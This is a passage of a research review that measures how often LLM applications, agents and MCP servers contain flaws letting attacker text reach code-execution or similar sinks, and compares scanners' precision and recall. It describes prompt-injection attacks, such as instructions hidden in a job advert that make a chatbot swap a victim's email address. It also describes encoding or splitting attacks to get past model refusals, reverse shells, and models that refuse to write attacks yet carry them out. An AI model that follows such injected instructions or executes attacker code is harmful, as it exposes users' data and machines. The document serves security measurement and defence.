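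Cui then reproduced 22 of the behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on use. The 22 were not chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often such operations are flawed. Still, most of them would have looked alarming to someone searching only for dangerous functions.

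The model can also break a path, because part of its input may not affect its reply. *Sightline* examined call sites from 2,103 groups of related repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the values inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the reply. A scanner that assumes every input affects the reply would wrongly connect these values to it. The *Sightline* tool could use the model's internal attention weights to discard 44% to 66% of these false connections while missing about 1% of the true ones.

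For a security survey, even that error rate may be an overestimate. *Sightline* analyses individual recorded calls, but whether a model uses an input depends partly on what the input contains. A model may ignore a customer's name in an ordinary request but follow an instruction that an attacker has typed into the name field. A scanner that discarded the name field because the model ignored it in ordinary requests would miss a real flaw.

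### A larger scan with fewer paths to code execution

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) scanned 5,399 Python projects in *AgentFlow*, which shares several authors with TaintP2X. They searched GitHub for code that imports any of five agent frameworks, then removed copies and archived projects. They set no minimum number of stars, so the sample includes the little-known projects that TaintP2X left out.

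AgentFlow also addresses a weakness in ordinary path tracing. When an agent framework handles the tool calls, nothing in the developer's own code passes the model's reply to the tool, so a scanner can miss the connection. AgentFlow has rules for 143 such framework features and uses them to draw a graph of each program's agents, prompts, tools, memory and approval steps. It reports a risk if a prompt can influence an agent that can both call a sensitive tool and supply the tool's input. A tool can therefore count as a risk even if a person must approve it before it runs.

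The tool flagged 238 projects (4.4%), almost three times the rate in the earlier scan. Most of the increase comes from counting more kinds of harm. The largest group is 129 projects with agents that can send data to the outside world. Only 41 projects (0.8% of the sample) have a path to command or code execution, slightly below the 1.0% to 1.6% from TaintP2X. Two different samples and methods give rates close to 1%, which is somewhat reassuring. But both tools analyze only Python, and the teams overlap, so the tools may miss some of the same flaws.

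The rates for individual frameworks vary far more. AgentFlow flagged 18% of LlamaIndex projects (27 of 146) and 14% of those using OpenAI's agent library (63 of 442), but 3.5% of LangChain projects (133 of 3,823) and 1.1% of CrewAI projects (10 of 947). CrewAI may be safer, or AgentFlow may be worse at analysing it, since AgentFlow has rules for only 15 CrewAI features, compared with 48 for OpenAI's library. LangChain projects make up 71% of the sample, so a different mix of frameworks would change the overall rate considerably.

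Wang and colleagues checked 100 of their reports by hand and judged 73 to be real. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 contained a genuine path, but to a tool that the reviewers considered too limited to be dangerous. Thirteen of these tools could access local files but not change or delete them, seven could only read from a database, and five were restricted calculators. Someone worried about stolen passwords might well count a tool that reads local files as a real risk. The precision could therefore range from 73% to 98%, depending on which tools the reviewer considers dangerous.

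The reviewers also examined 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no report from AgentFlow, and found that it had missed a risk in 9 of them. Common causes were tools attached while the program was running and developers' own wrappers around commands. The total number of risky agents missed depends on how many such agents the collection contains. If it contained 3,000, for example, AgentFlow would have missed about 270 risky agents at that rate, more than the number of projects it flagged.

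### Scans by AI agents

Since 2026, researchers have also been using AI agents to look for these flaws. In the JavaScript study by Ni and colleagues, agents read the code, propose a flaw, write an exploit and run it, then use the result to improve the next attempt. They do this without a conventional analysis engine for tracing data. The agents confirmed 84% of known flaws in public collections, while earlier program-analysis tools confirmed less than 22%. They also produced working exploits for 36 of 260 recently released packages (14%), compared with two at most for the traditional tools.

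The comparison suggests that rule-based scans can miss most of the flaws in JavaScript, a language family that neither TaintP2X nor AgentFlow covers. However, the 14% is not a rate for LLM applications, because the packages were general-purpose software and most of their flaws presumably have nothing to do with a model. An exploit in this study may also call a package's function directly, without showing that any application exposes it to outsiders.

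*AgentLens* uses AI agents to look for flaws in agent software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, searches the source code for weaknesses, and the system combines its findings with public vulnerability reports and a map of the program's defences. It then works out possible attack paths and tests them on a running copy. On five popular programming agents, including Aider and Cline, it derived 70 paths and triggered a flaw on 44 (63%). The flaws include code injection and other types, such as unauthorised file access. Twelve have received CVE entries so far.

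A scanner's good benchmark score can mean little for unfamiliar software. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) tested a conventional scanner on 22 small samples containing 42 flaws. It found 40 of them with 6 false alarms, a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. When the *AgentLens* team ran the same scanner on Langflow, it found no flaws that they could validate, while AgentFuzz found 3 and their own system found 11. The team tested only one application and had an interest in the outcome, but the drop in the scanner's performance is too large to dismiss easily.

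Five agents are far too few to estimate prevalence, and the team chose them for their popularity. A larger survey could be run in a reasonable time. An audit took about 40 minutes on average, so auditing all 4,772 repositories from the TaintP2X study would take about 132 days on one machine, or a week on twenty. Installing and running thousands of different applications so that they can be attacked would be harder.

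## Attacking running copies in a laboratory

A scanner can trace a path from a model's reply to `exec` without showing that an attacker could use it. The model might never choose the tool in question, or a check might reject the attacker's input. Researchers can test this by attacking a copy of the application on their own machines, which puts nobody else's server at risk. If text typed into the chat box runs as code, an attacker can use the path. Because of ethical concerns, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025), ran five applications in their own containers instead of attacking public websites.

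The studies described here each cover only 5 or 20 applications, because someone has to install every application, connect it to a model and find out where it accepts requests.

### Writing requests that reach a sink

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for faults. Many fuzzers randomly change a few bytes of an input at a time. This works for image files, but it turns a chat message into gibberish, and a model that receives gibberish won't choose the tool the tester wants to attack.

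*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) describes AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that writes its tests as ordinary requests. (Fengyu Liu, the lead author, is not the Tong Liu whose team built LLMSmith and attacked 51 applications.) AgentFuzz first searches the source code for sinks, then works backward from each one through the functions that call it and collects their names. Developers usually name a function after what it does, so a language model can guess from the names what a user would ask for. If a function called `calculator` leads to `eval`, the model writes a request to use the calculator on a sum.

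AgentFuzz sends this request to the running copy and records which functions run. Most first attempts miss the sink, so it needs a way to tell which ones are worth improving. It gives each request a score:

score = 0.5 × meaning + 0.5 × (1 ÷ distance) − penalty

A language model assigns the meaning score, from 0 to 10, by comparing the functions that ran with those that lead to the sink. Distance is the number of program steps between the closest point the request reached and the sink. The penalty is 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already picked the request and 0.1 for each time it has picked the same chain of functions, so that it doesn't keep trying one unpromising idea.

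If a request scores 8 for meaning and gets within two steps of the sink, and AgentFuzz has picked it once before, its total score is 4 + 0.25 − 0.3, or 3.95. On these scales, meaning matters far more than distance, which can add at most half a point until the request reaches the sink. Distance is also often unavailable because many agents look up a tool by name while running. The analysis then can't connect the tool to the rest of the program, so AgentFuzz treats the distance as infinite.

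AgentFuzz then changes the best request in one of two ways. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request to suit the right one. If the agent chose the right tool but the tool's input failed a condition in the code, AgentFuzz uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to calculate an input that would pass. It then finds the words in the request that became the tool's input and replaces them. One such condition was in an agent's document search tool, which ran part of its input as code only if the input included a certain keyword.

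Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts harmless test code, such as an instruction to print a number. It reports a flaw only if monitoring code inside the application finds that the test code arrives at the sink in a form that would run. AgentFuzz stops testing a sink after five minutes.

### Thirty-four flaws in 14 of 20 applications

To choose their targets, Fengyu Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for terms such as "AI Agent", sorted the results by stars and kept 20 applications that had more than 1,000 stars and offered a web service. Thirteen of them had more than 10,000 stars. They chose web services because remote attackers can reach them. The results may not apply to desktop programs or little-known projects.

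AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the 20 applications, and 23 of the flaws had received CVE entries when the paper appeared. Twenty of the 34 let an attacker run code. Of these, 13 involve generated code, five involve system commands, and two involve a template engine, which fills in prewritten text and can also execute expressions inside it. Of the remaining 14 flaws, four affect database queries and ten are server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, such as machines on an internal network.

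Eleven of the 20 applications (55%) had at least one flaw that allows code execution, so the headline figure of 14 (70%) is too high as a rate for RCE. Both rates are imprecise because the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for 14 of 20 runs from about 48% to 85%. Seven of the 20 code execution flaws are in one application, Bisheng.

A model may write harmless test code that prints a number but refuse to write an attack. The researchers therefore replaced the test code by hand with malicious code, such as a reverse shell. A reverse shell opens a connection from the attacked server to the attacker, giving the attacker a command line on the server. They exploited all 34 flaws. For 14, they had to add prompt injection text to get past the model or the developer's instructions, and for five they had to escape a restriction on what the code could do.

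All 14 flaws that needed prompt injection allow code execution. None of the SSRF or database flaws needed it, perhaps because a request to fetch a web page looks innocent whatever the address. The researchers also found that developers often relied on the prompt for protection. For example, the prompt in Microsoft's TaskWeaver included an instruction to reject requests with potential security risks, which the researchers bypassed.

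AutoGPT shows how much the result can depend on which part of an application a tester attacks. AgentFuzz found three flaws in it, including both template flaws, whereas Tong Liu and colleagues had counted none in an earlier version that ran generated code in a container. As the AgentFuzz paper points out, developers who isolate the code execution tool may leave dangerous functions elsewhere, such as in the code that reads the model's reply.

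### What one request can miss

Because AgentFuzz reports a flaw only after its test code reaches a sink, it should produce few false alarms, and all 34 of its reports were correct. It examined 828 calls to dangerous functions, and when the researchers manually reviewed 83 that it had judged safe, they found one flaw it had missed. Users couldn't control the input to 78 of the other calls, and strict checks protected the remaining four.

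The paper reports a recall of 97%, or 34 of 35 flaws, but the 35 include only those that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith found and, apparently, the one from this review. One miss in a sample of 83 suggests about 10 among all 794 calls that AgentFuzz judged safe, which would put its recall at about 77%. This estimate is very rough, since the sample is compatible with anything from about 2 to 50 missed flaws in total.

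The missed flaw was in Devika, an agent that writes software. Devika stores the attacker's text after one message and passes it to the sink only after a second message, but AgentFuzz attacks with a single message. When the *AgentLens* team ran AgentFuzz on the programming agent Aider, AgentFuzz generated 30 requests and none reached a sink. *AgentLens*, which spreads an attack over as many as five messages, confirmed eight flaws in Aider. But some of the flaws it counts are less direct than RCE. One of its CVE entries, for the agent MetaGPT, concerns a planted coding standard that makes the agent write insecure database code.

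AgentFuzz could not run on most of the known flaws that He and colleagues collected, but where it does run, it can find flaws quite easily. With its methods for rewording requests switched off, it still found 25 of the 34 flaws with only its first attempts. Testing an application took about three and a half hours of processor time on average and cost at most $6.90 in model fees.

### Two error rates for LLMSmith

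Fengyu Liu and colleagues write that AgentFuzz is 33 times more precise than LLMSmith, the earlier tool that combines a code scan with prepared attacks. When they ran LLMSmith on their 20 applications, 10 of its 342 reports were correct, so 97% were wrong. Tong Liu and colleagues, however, report a false positive rate of 2.0% for LLMSmith in their own paper. Both figures can be right because the two teams tested different software and counted different errors.

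| | LLMSmith paper | AgentFuzz paper |
|---|---|---|
| Software tested | 11 frameworks | 20 applications |
| Results checked | 51 chains of function calls | 342 reported flaws |
| What counted as correct | The chain exists in the code | A user's request can exploit the flaw |
| Share correct | 98% | 2.9% |

A chain of function calls can exist without being exploitable. Of LLMSmith's 51 chains, 44 could run arbitrary code, so LLMSmith was correct 86% of the time on frameworks by a standard closer to the AgentFuzz paper's. That is lower than 98% but far above 2.9%.

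Most of the remaining difference probably comes from differences in the software analyzed. LLMSmith looks for chains of calls that begin at a function meant for users and end at a dangerous one, without tracing the data that passes between them. A framework has few such chains, and people can check each one, as Tong Liu's team did. A whole application calls dangerous functions for many ordinary purposes, often with input that no user controls. Fengyu Liu's team seems to have counted the chains before any such manual check.

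The 33-fold difference therefore applies to the unreviewed output of a scanner on whole applications. It is not a reason to discount the flaws that Tong Liu's team confirmed in frameworks, or the 16 applications on which the team achieved RCE.

LLMSmith also found fewer flaws than AgentFuzz, 10 compared with 34. Of the 25 it missed from the list of 35, 16 involved functions that it doesn't look for, since its list of sinks has only three entries. It found 10 of the 19 flaws that involved functions it does look for.

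### Attacks that need several tools

An agent asked to fix a bug might search the web for a patch, download it, save it to a file and run the file. Each step is reasonable, but together they let whoever wrote the web page run code on the agent's machine. A tester who examines the search tool and the execution tool separately could miss this flaw.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such sequences in 20 popular open-source projects with 998 tools between them. Its program finds tools that contain a sink, then works backward to others that could supply the input, either directly or through a shared file or database. A language model discards sequences that make no sense as a task. In a manual check of 200 of the remaining sequences, 183 were correct at every step.

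Getting an agent to follow a particular sequence is harder, because small changes in wording can lead it to choose different tools. ChainFuzzer runs a draft request, compares what the agent did with the intended sequence and corrects the wording where they differ. On the 200 sequences, agents completed the intended steps in 27% of runs with the first draft and 95% after correction. ChainFuzzer accepts a request only after it works five times in a row, and 2,213 of its 2,388 candidate sequences passed.

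It then inserted attacks and reproduced 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 projects. Of these, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. Code execution accounts for 223 of the 365 (61%), close to the 59% in the AgentFuzz results. In 71 of the 223 (almost a third), the attack came from material the agent read, such as a web page or file, so testing only what a user can type would have missed them.

ChainFuzzer's rate of 19 out of 20 projects adds less to the AgentFuzz result than it seems to, because the two studies share 13 projects and AgentFuzz had already found flaws in 12 of them. Both studies also use the same list of sinks. ChainFuzzer's other seven projects include the frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex, as well as OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, reaching a command tool shows a flaw only if the person giving the instruction shouldn't be allowed to run commands.

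The total of 365 also depends on how the researchers count. They found only 199 tools with a sink, so some of the flaws must end at the same tool, and one repair there might close several. ChainFuzzer counted a generated-code flaw only if it observed an effect of the test code, but it counted a system-command flaw, the largest group with 121, if the attacker's text reached the function that runs commands. The paper reports no CVE entries, so it is still unclear how many of the flaws the developers would accept.

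### What the model refuses

Models often refuse requests that look malicious, which can hide a flaw in the surrounding software. Wu and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-5.1, which ran all 20 of their projects. They tried an undisguised attack five times on each of 100 of their confirmed flaws, 20 of each type, and it worked in 91 of 500 trials (18%). They then tried five disguised versions of each attack, for instance by encoding it or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, and 443 of 500 trials (89%) succeeded. For flaws that involve running generated code, the success rate rose from 7% to 82%.

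These percentages apply to flaws that ChainFuzzer had already exploited, so they do not measure an attacker's chances against an unfamiliar application. But they show how much a survey's result can depend on persistence. On the same software, ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 flaws with disguises and 132 without them, so a survey that made only undisguised attempts would have missed nearly two-thirds of the flaws.

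Pedro and colleagues studied attacks on database queries written by a model, varying both the model and the attacker. These attacks let an attacker read or change data but are not in themselves RCE. Their test application was a job site with a chatbot built on LangChain. With LangChain's default prompt, a plain request to delete a table or show all its contents worked in all 20 attempts. After the researchers added instructions not to change the database or reveal other users' data, reworded requests still succeeded every time.

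The researchers also hid instructions in a job advertisement, which the chatbot read while answering someone else. In one such attack, the chatbot replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker reset the password and take over the account. It then answered the victim's original question as if nothing had happened.

The researchers tried seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Direct attacks worked on all seven, though GPT-4 required the most elaborate wording. Five models could run both of LangChain's database chatbots reliably. Guanaco and Tulu, two of the smaller models, made too many mistakes to run the more complex chatbot, so the researchers could not test it with them. An application can therefore look safe only because its model is too weak to run it properly.

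The same team then tested five existing applications with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (one worked properly only with GPT-4). Two hired security analysts each had up to three hours per application. The researchers also trained a small language model to write attacks automatically and gave it up to 40 attempts at each. Counting each relevant combination of application, model and type of attack gives these results:

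| Attacker | Successes with GPT-3.5 | Successes with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hired analysts | 10 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Automated tool | 9 of 11 | 2 of 12 |

The analysts succeeded with GPT-4 every time, although the automated tool's results alone would have made it look like a strong defence. All five applications were vulnerable to at least one attack, but this is not a prevalence rate, because the researchers searched specifically for projects that use a model to write database queries, and two of the five came from the same repository.

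In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) ran five SSRF scenarios on seven models in their own test application and also found that susceptibility varied substantially. All these results come from particular models, and newer ones may refuse more of the attacks. A server's owner can also switch models at any time without changing the rest of the application, so a laboratory result for the old model may no longer hold.

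### What a copy hides

Testers who install their own copy also choose how to configure it. If they switch on LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` option, for example, they learn what could happen on servers that have it on, but not how many such servers there are. If they leave it off, they may call the software safe while many of its users are exposed.

Database permissions also affect what an attack can do. In the job site that Pedro and colleagues built, the chatbot's database account could read and change everything. A read-only account would have stopped the attacks that deleted tables or replaced an email address, but the chatbot could still have revealed other users' data. Dataherald, one of the five existing applications, had code that blocked changes to the database, and the analysts could only manipulate its answers.

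A copy may also have no login, or the tester may already be logged in. Fengyu Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can use the application normally, and they give AgentFuzz the address where the application accepts requests. On a public website with no login, that attacker could be anyone on the internet. In a company's internal tool, the attacker might have to be an employee or someone who had stolen an employee's password, so far fewer people could exploit the same flaw.

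Other protections may exist only in production. A company might run generated code in a separate sandbox or block outgoing connections, which would stop a reverse shell from reaching the attacker. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that network rules, sandbox permissions and available credentials can change whether their attacks work. They ran all their tests on one Apple computer, whose protections may differ from those on a company's servers.

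But a production system can also be less safe than a laboratory copy. As Zhang and Nian point out, many security failures in agent systems come from exposed credentials and excessive permissions in deployments. A fresh copy has no customer data, and its only valuable secret may be the tester's own key for the model, whereas the same exploit on a real server could reach passwords for other systems. The owner may also have added tools that the tester never installed, or may still be running a version with flaws that the developers have since fixed.

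Testers could narrow the gap between laboratory results and real deployments by attacking each application twice, once with its default settings and once with the settings its documentation recommends for a public server. They could also record which attacks require an account. The AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and prompt-to-SQL studies do not break down their results this way, so their counts can't show how many flaws would remain exploitable in a carefully configured deployment.

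## Testing the tool servers that models call

The application in the spreadsheet example runs the model's code itself. Many newer applications leave such work to MCP servers, often written by other developers. Public directories list tens of thousands of these servers, usually with a link to the source code, so researchers have scanned more of them than of ordinary LLM applications.

### From an argument to a shell command

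When an application connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the tool's inputs and their types. The application passes this list to the model. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value, or argument, for each input. The application forwards these to the server, which runs the function behind the tool (its handler).

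Suppose the spreadsheet company uses an MCP server with a tool that converts old files to a newer format. The tool's handler takes a file name and pastes it into a shell command. The shell treats some characters as instructions, so a specially written name can make it run a second command. The schema doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the name to be text.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a remote code execution flaw in bytebot, an agent that operates a computer desktop and has about 11,000 GitHub stars. Its tool for writing files pastes the destination path into a command that runs with administrator rights, and the researchers used this flaw to open a reverse shell inside bytebot's container. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes a chart-drawing server that passes its argument straight to `eval`.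 In other servers, the argument becomes part of a file path, which can let an attacker read or overwrite files outside the intended folder.

The conversion tool has the same flaw as the spreadsheet application, because text from a model reaches a sink without an adequate check. Here the sink is in a program whose developer never sees the prompt and doesn't know which model will call the tool. The flaw is often easier to fix in a tool, though. The conversion tool needs only a file name, not a whole program, so its developer can pass the name to the converter as a separate value that no shell interprets. Sun and colleagues consider this the strongest of the common defences because it removes the opening for an attack without having to recognise one.

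### Servers on the user's own computer

Many MCP servers accept no network connections. The application starts these local servers on the user's machine and exchanges messages with them directly, whereas it reaches remote servers over the web. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. About 44% could only be installed locally, 50% were only remote, and 5% offered both options.

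An attacker can't connect to a local server, so they have to get the model to read their text, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the user asks it to summarise. If the model follows the instructions, the attacker's command runs on the user's computer. Calling this remote code execution is reasonable because the attacker may be anywhere. But users who type a malicious request themselves only attack their own machines. Sun and colleagues gave their test requests directly to the agent, so for local servers their exploits show that a request can lead to a command being run, but not that an outsider could deliver the request.

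The user may also be able to stop the attack. By default, the desktop applications that Li and Gao studied ask for approval before each tool call, although users can switch to a mode that skips this step.

Where a server runs can also determine whether its flaw is model-mediated. An attacker has to go through the model to reach a local server, but can call a remote server's tools directly if the server requires no login.

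### 106 flaws exploited through a model

Sun and colleagues began with 47,647 GitHub repositories that matched MCP-related keywords and tags. They removed clients, documentation, copies and servers in less common languages, which left 39,884 servers in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their scanner, VIPER-MCP, uses static taint analysis to find paths from a tool's arguments to functions that run shell commands, send web requests or open files. It then identifies which tool contains each path, because the attack succeeds only if the model calls that tool.

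For each path, a language model writes four differently worded requests. An agent connected to a running copy of the server tries to carry them out, while monitoring code records what reaches the dangerous functions. VIPER-MCP then improves the requests over several rounds, much as AgentFuzz does.

The scan found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have received CVE entries. The researchers counted a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the attacker's value reached the sink and the attack had a visible effect. Even if every flaw were in a different repository, the rate would be only 0.27%. The rate for RCE is lower, since the 106 include flaws that only expose files or send web requests. Three of the seven examples the paper lists allow command execution.

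The true rate is probably higher. VIPER-MCP doesn't look for arguments that reach `eval` or a database query, so it would have missed the chart-drawing server. It also excludes tools whose purpose is to run commands. And it can only attack servers that start, so a flawed server that failed to start would count as safe. The paper does not report how many of the 39,884 servers started.

In tests, VIPER-MCP missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws (7.7%) and raised no false alarms on 130 others that two experts had judged free of such flaws. One existing scanner missed 64% of the flawed servers and raised false alarms on 43% of the others. A second missed 73% and raised false alarms on 25%.

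However, 67 of the 130 flawed servers were in the test because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. If it found all of those again, the 10 misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of 16%. The researchers had also confirmed beforehand that all 63 would run, so even this rate leaves out flaws in servers that won't start.

### How often the model passes the attack on

Models often change a suspicious argument before sending it, so a tester who tries an attack only once can miss a flaw. On one server for working with code projects, the agent repeatedly replaced the malicious value with a harmless one, and the attack succeeded only in the eighth round. On another server, the agent replaced an altered project number with an ordinary one, and the attack took five rounds.

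Sun and colleagues also compared five models as attack writers and as the agent under attack. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in at most 2 of the 130 servers, because the model usually refused to write them. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 servers with Claude as the agent, only slightly fewer than the 84 to 88 with the other four models. A model that refuses to write an attack may still carry one out when the request looks like routine work. A scanner that relies on such a model to write attacks could also report almost no flaws in software that has many.

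*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (July 2026) tests whether a model can be made to refuse more of these calls. It uses 53 reported flaws in 45 servers, collected from the US National Vulnerability Database and the GitHub pages of 100 MCP servers. At least 29 of the 53 flaws (55%) could let an attacker run code: 27 command injections and two code injections. Like other figures from public records, this percentage doesn't show how common such flaws are among servers.

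The researchers built 792 attack prompts from these flaws and gave them to GPT-4o. Without defences, the model passed the harmful argument to the tool in 56.61% of attempts, and at least once for 63.89% of the prompts. The researchers then tried adding warnings to the tool descriptions and asking the model to reconsider each call.

| Warning in the tool description | Success without reconsidering | Success with reconsidering |
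|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this class of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the likely flaw | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The percentages are consistent with three attempts per prompt, which would make 0.04% a single success in 2,376 attempts. Oddly, a warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a general one. Perhaps any specific warning makes the model more suspicious. All the reported tests used malicious prompts, so they don't show how often a more suspicious model would refuse ordinary requests.

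The prompts were also written in advance, whereas VIPER-MCP rewords a request after each failure. A persistent attacker would therefore probably do better than 0.04%. Wu and colleagues' results with disguised attacks also suggest this.

### Nineteen thousand repositories and a change of unit

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company TrendAI analysed more than 19,000 open-source MCP repositories and estimate that 600 to 1,650 of them (3.1% to 8.6%) contain exploitable flaws. This is much higher than VIPER-MCP's 0.27%.

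An AI agent based on Google's Gemini read the source code and reported 17,558 flaws. A second pass, with instructions to be more critical, left just over 15,000. The researchers took a random sample of 2,287, had a second agent check them, and then reviewed the 438 that it kept. They judged 93 exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

Oliveira and Fiser then multiply 4.1% by 19,000 repositories to get their central estimate of about 770. But 4.1% is a share of reported flaws, so it should be multiplied by the 15,000 reports, which gives about 610 flaws. The 93 genuine flaws appear to come from 68 repositories. At that ratio, 610 flaws would be spread over roughly 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the 19,000.

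Of the 93 flaws, 21 (22.5%) are RCE. The same calculation gives about 140 RCE flaws, in at most 0.7% of the repositories. That is close to the 0.8% of agent projects in which AgentFlow found a path to code or command execution. The real number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 reports that the second agent discarded. It could also be lower, because the researchers judged the flaws from source code and don't describe attacks on running servers.

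The rate in Li and Gao's study also depends on the denominator. They collected 67,057 entries from six registries in mid-2025 and flagged 833 servers, or 1.2% of all entries. The code scan covered only four of the registries, and the flagged servers are 1.6% of the 52,539 entries there. Li and Gao report rates of 1.2% to 4.4% for individual registries, dividing by what they describe as the number of tools extracted. Dividing the 833 servers by the sum of those tool counts gives 2.7%. Li and Gao checked 41 flagged servers by hand and found an unchecked path from argument to sink in 37, but they didn't attack the servers.

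In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) used software that produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws from 10,121 servers. Almost a third of the reports involve several tools. For example, one tool may block dangerous commands but run a script that another tool has just written. The researchers tested 150 reports from 100 servers in a sandbox and reproduced 124 (83%). They called the tools directly, so a confirmed report doesn't show that a model would make the same calls. Some of these reports concern tools meant to run commands, which Sun and colleagues would not count as flawed.

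Existing scanners are much less precise. On the same 100 servers, Zha and colleagues could reproduce only 27 of 141 reports from Semgrep. Chen, An and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking MCP Security* that existing scanners flag 96.89% of servers as risky, but that fewer than half of the alerts the researchers sampled were real. In June 2025, VirusTotal (2025) paused an AI review of 17,845 MCP projects after a few hundred because it was producing so many findings.

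| Study | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Count | Manual check or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | 67,057 registry entries | Flagged servers | 833 | Unsafe path in 37 of 41 |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | Flaws reported by AI | Over 15,000 | 93 of 2,287 judged exploitable |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | Reports | 27,123 | 124 of 150 reproduced |
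| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Flaws exploited through a model | 106 | All 106 exploited |

### Missing logins and malicious servers

Some headline percentages mostly measure problems other than remote code execution. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, a follow-up on 9,695 servers, identifies security issues in 5,832 (60%). In 3,573 of these, the only issue was that the server didn't require a login. TrendAI excluded those, which left 2,259 servers (23%) with 4,982 issues. Of these issues, 2,054 are also missing logins, and only 577 are command or code injection.

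Most of the 4,982 issues that TrendAI calls "confirmed" in the 2,259 servers have presumably had no human review. They come from the company's earlier audit, in which people reviewed only 438 reports and upheld 93.

A missing login matters a great deal on a remote server if one of its tools runs commands, because anyone can then execute code without needing a model or a programming mistake. It hardly matters on a local server, which outsiders can't reach. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities. The study also found that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a common login standard, but this figure doesn't measure how many had exploitable code. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports a similar count of about 1,000 exposed servers without access controls.

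In a malicious server, the attacker is the developer, who might hide instructions to the model in a tool's description. TrendAI classes 185 of the issues in its total as malicious behaviour. Li and Gao found suspicious descriptions in only 18 servers, and most of those were demonstrations. Their search relied on lists of suspicious phrases and labels, so it could have missed a carefully worded description.

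### Dead and duplicate listings

Researchers don't agree on how many MCP servers exist. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers 17 marketplaces, including one from Tencent with about 1,000 entries and one from Baidu with about 45,000. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the official registry held 72,606 records in August 2026 but only 21,643 different servers, because each new version adds a record. Chen and colleagues collected 113,927 servers and had 64,611 left after removing duplicates.

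Many of the listed servers don't work. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classes 8,656 of 17,630 marketplace entries (49%) as valid. Afsar drew 400 locally installed JavaScript packages at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Of these, 195 responded properly, 53 needed credentials, and 150 failed for other reasons. Remote servers are no more reliable. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), 76 of 179 listed addresses accepted a connection, and Padilla found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

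A source-code scan can flag a server that no longer runs, so dead servers can add to both the flaw count and the total. A study that requires a working attack can't find flaws in dead servers, so they only lower its measured rate. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to repair broken servers and got 37,288 of their 64,611 servers running (58%). If the same share of Sun and colleagues' repositories could run, the maximum rate would be 0.46% instead of 0.27%.

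Even a clean list would count every server equally, although one may run on thousands of computers and another on none. TrendAI found that the average number of issues per affected server barely changes with GitHub stars. That average leaves out servers with no issues, so it doesn't show whether popular servers are less likely to have any flaws.

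## Testing public applications from outside

Server owners choose their own settings, which neither the source code nor a laboratory copy reveals. A tester can discover them by attacking the live server over the network, as an outsider would. In 2023, Tong Liu and colleagues used LLMSmith to attack 51 public web applications this way. They achieved RCE on 16 and presented the results at the security conference CCS in October 2024. The meaning of that figure depends on how they chose the applications and what they accepted as proof.

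### Tracing risky functions in frameworks

LLMSmith begins with frameworks because a faulty framework function can expose every application that passes outside text to it. The researchers looked for functions that application developers call directly, involve a language model, and end up running code from the model's reply or the user's input.

LLMSmith finds them by working backward from dangerous functions such as `exec`, as AgentFuzz does. One chain in LangChain starts at `create_csv_agent`, which sets up an agent to answer questions about a spreadsheet file. That function calls a similar one for tables, which loads a tool for running Python, and the tool passes the model's code to `exec`. When a function has no visible caller because the framework calls it indirectly, LLMSmith looks for code that uses the function's class and continues from there.

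LLMSmith is fast because it reads only the files that could be part of a chain. It searched 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds and found 51 chains, which is coincidentally also the number of applications the team tested. In an early comparison on six frameworks, LLMSmith found 38 chains and the general-purpose tool PyCG found 7. PyCG had produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after 24 hours.

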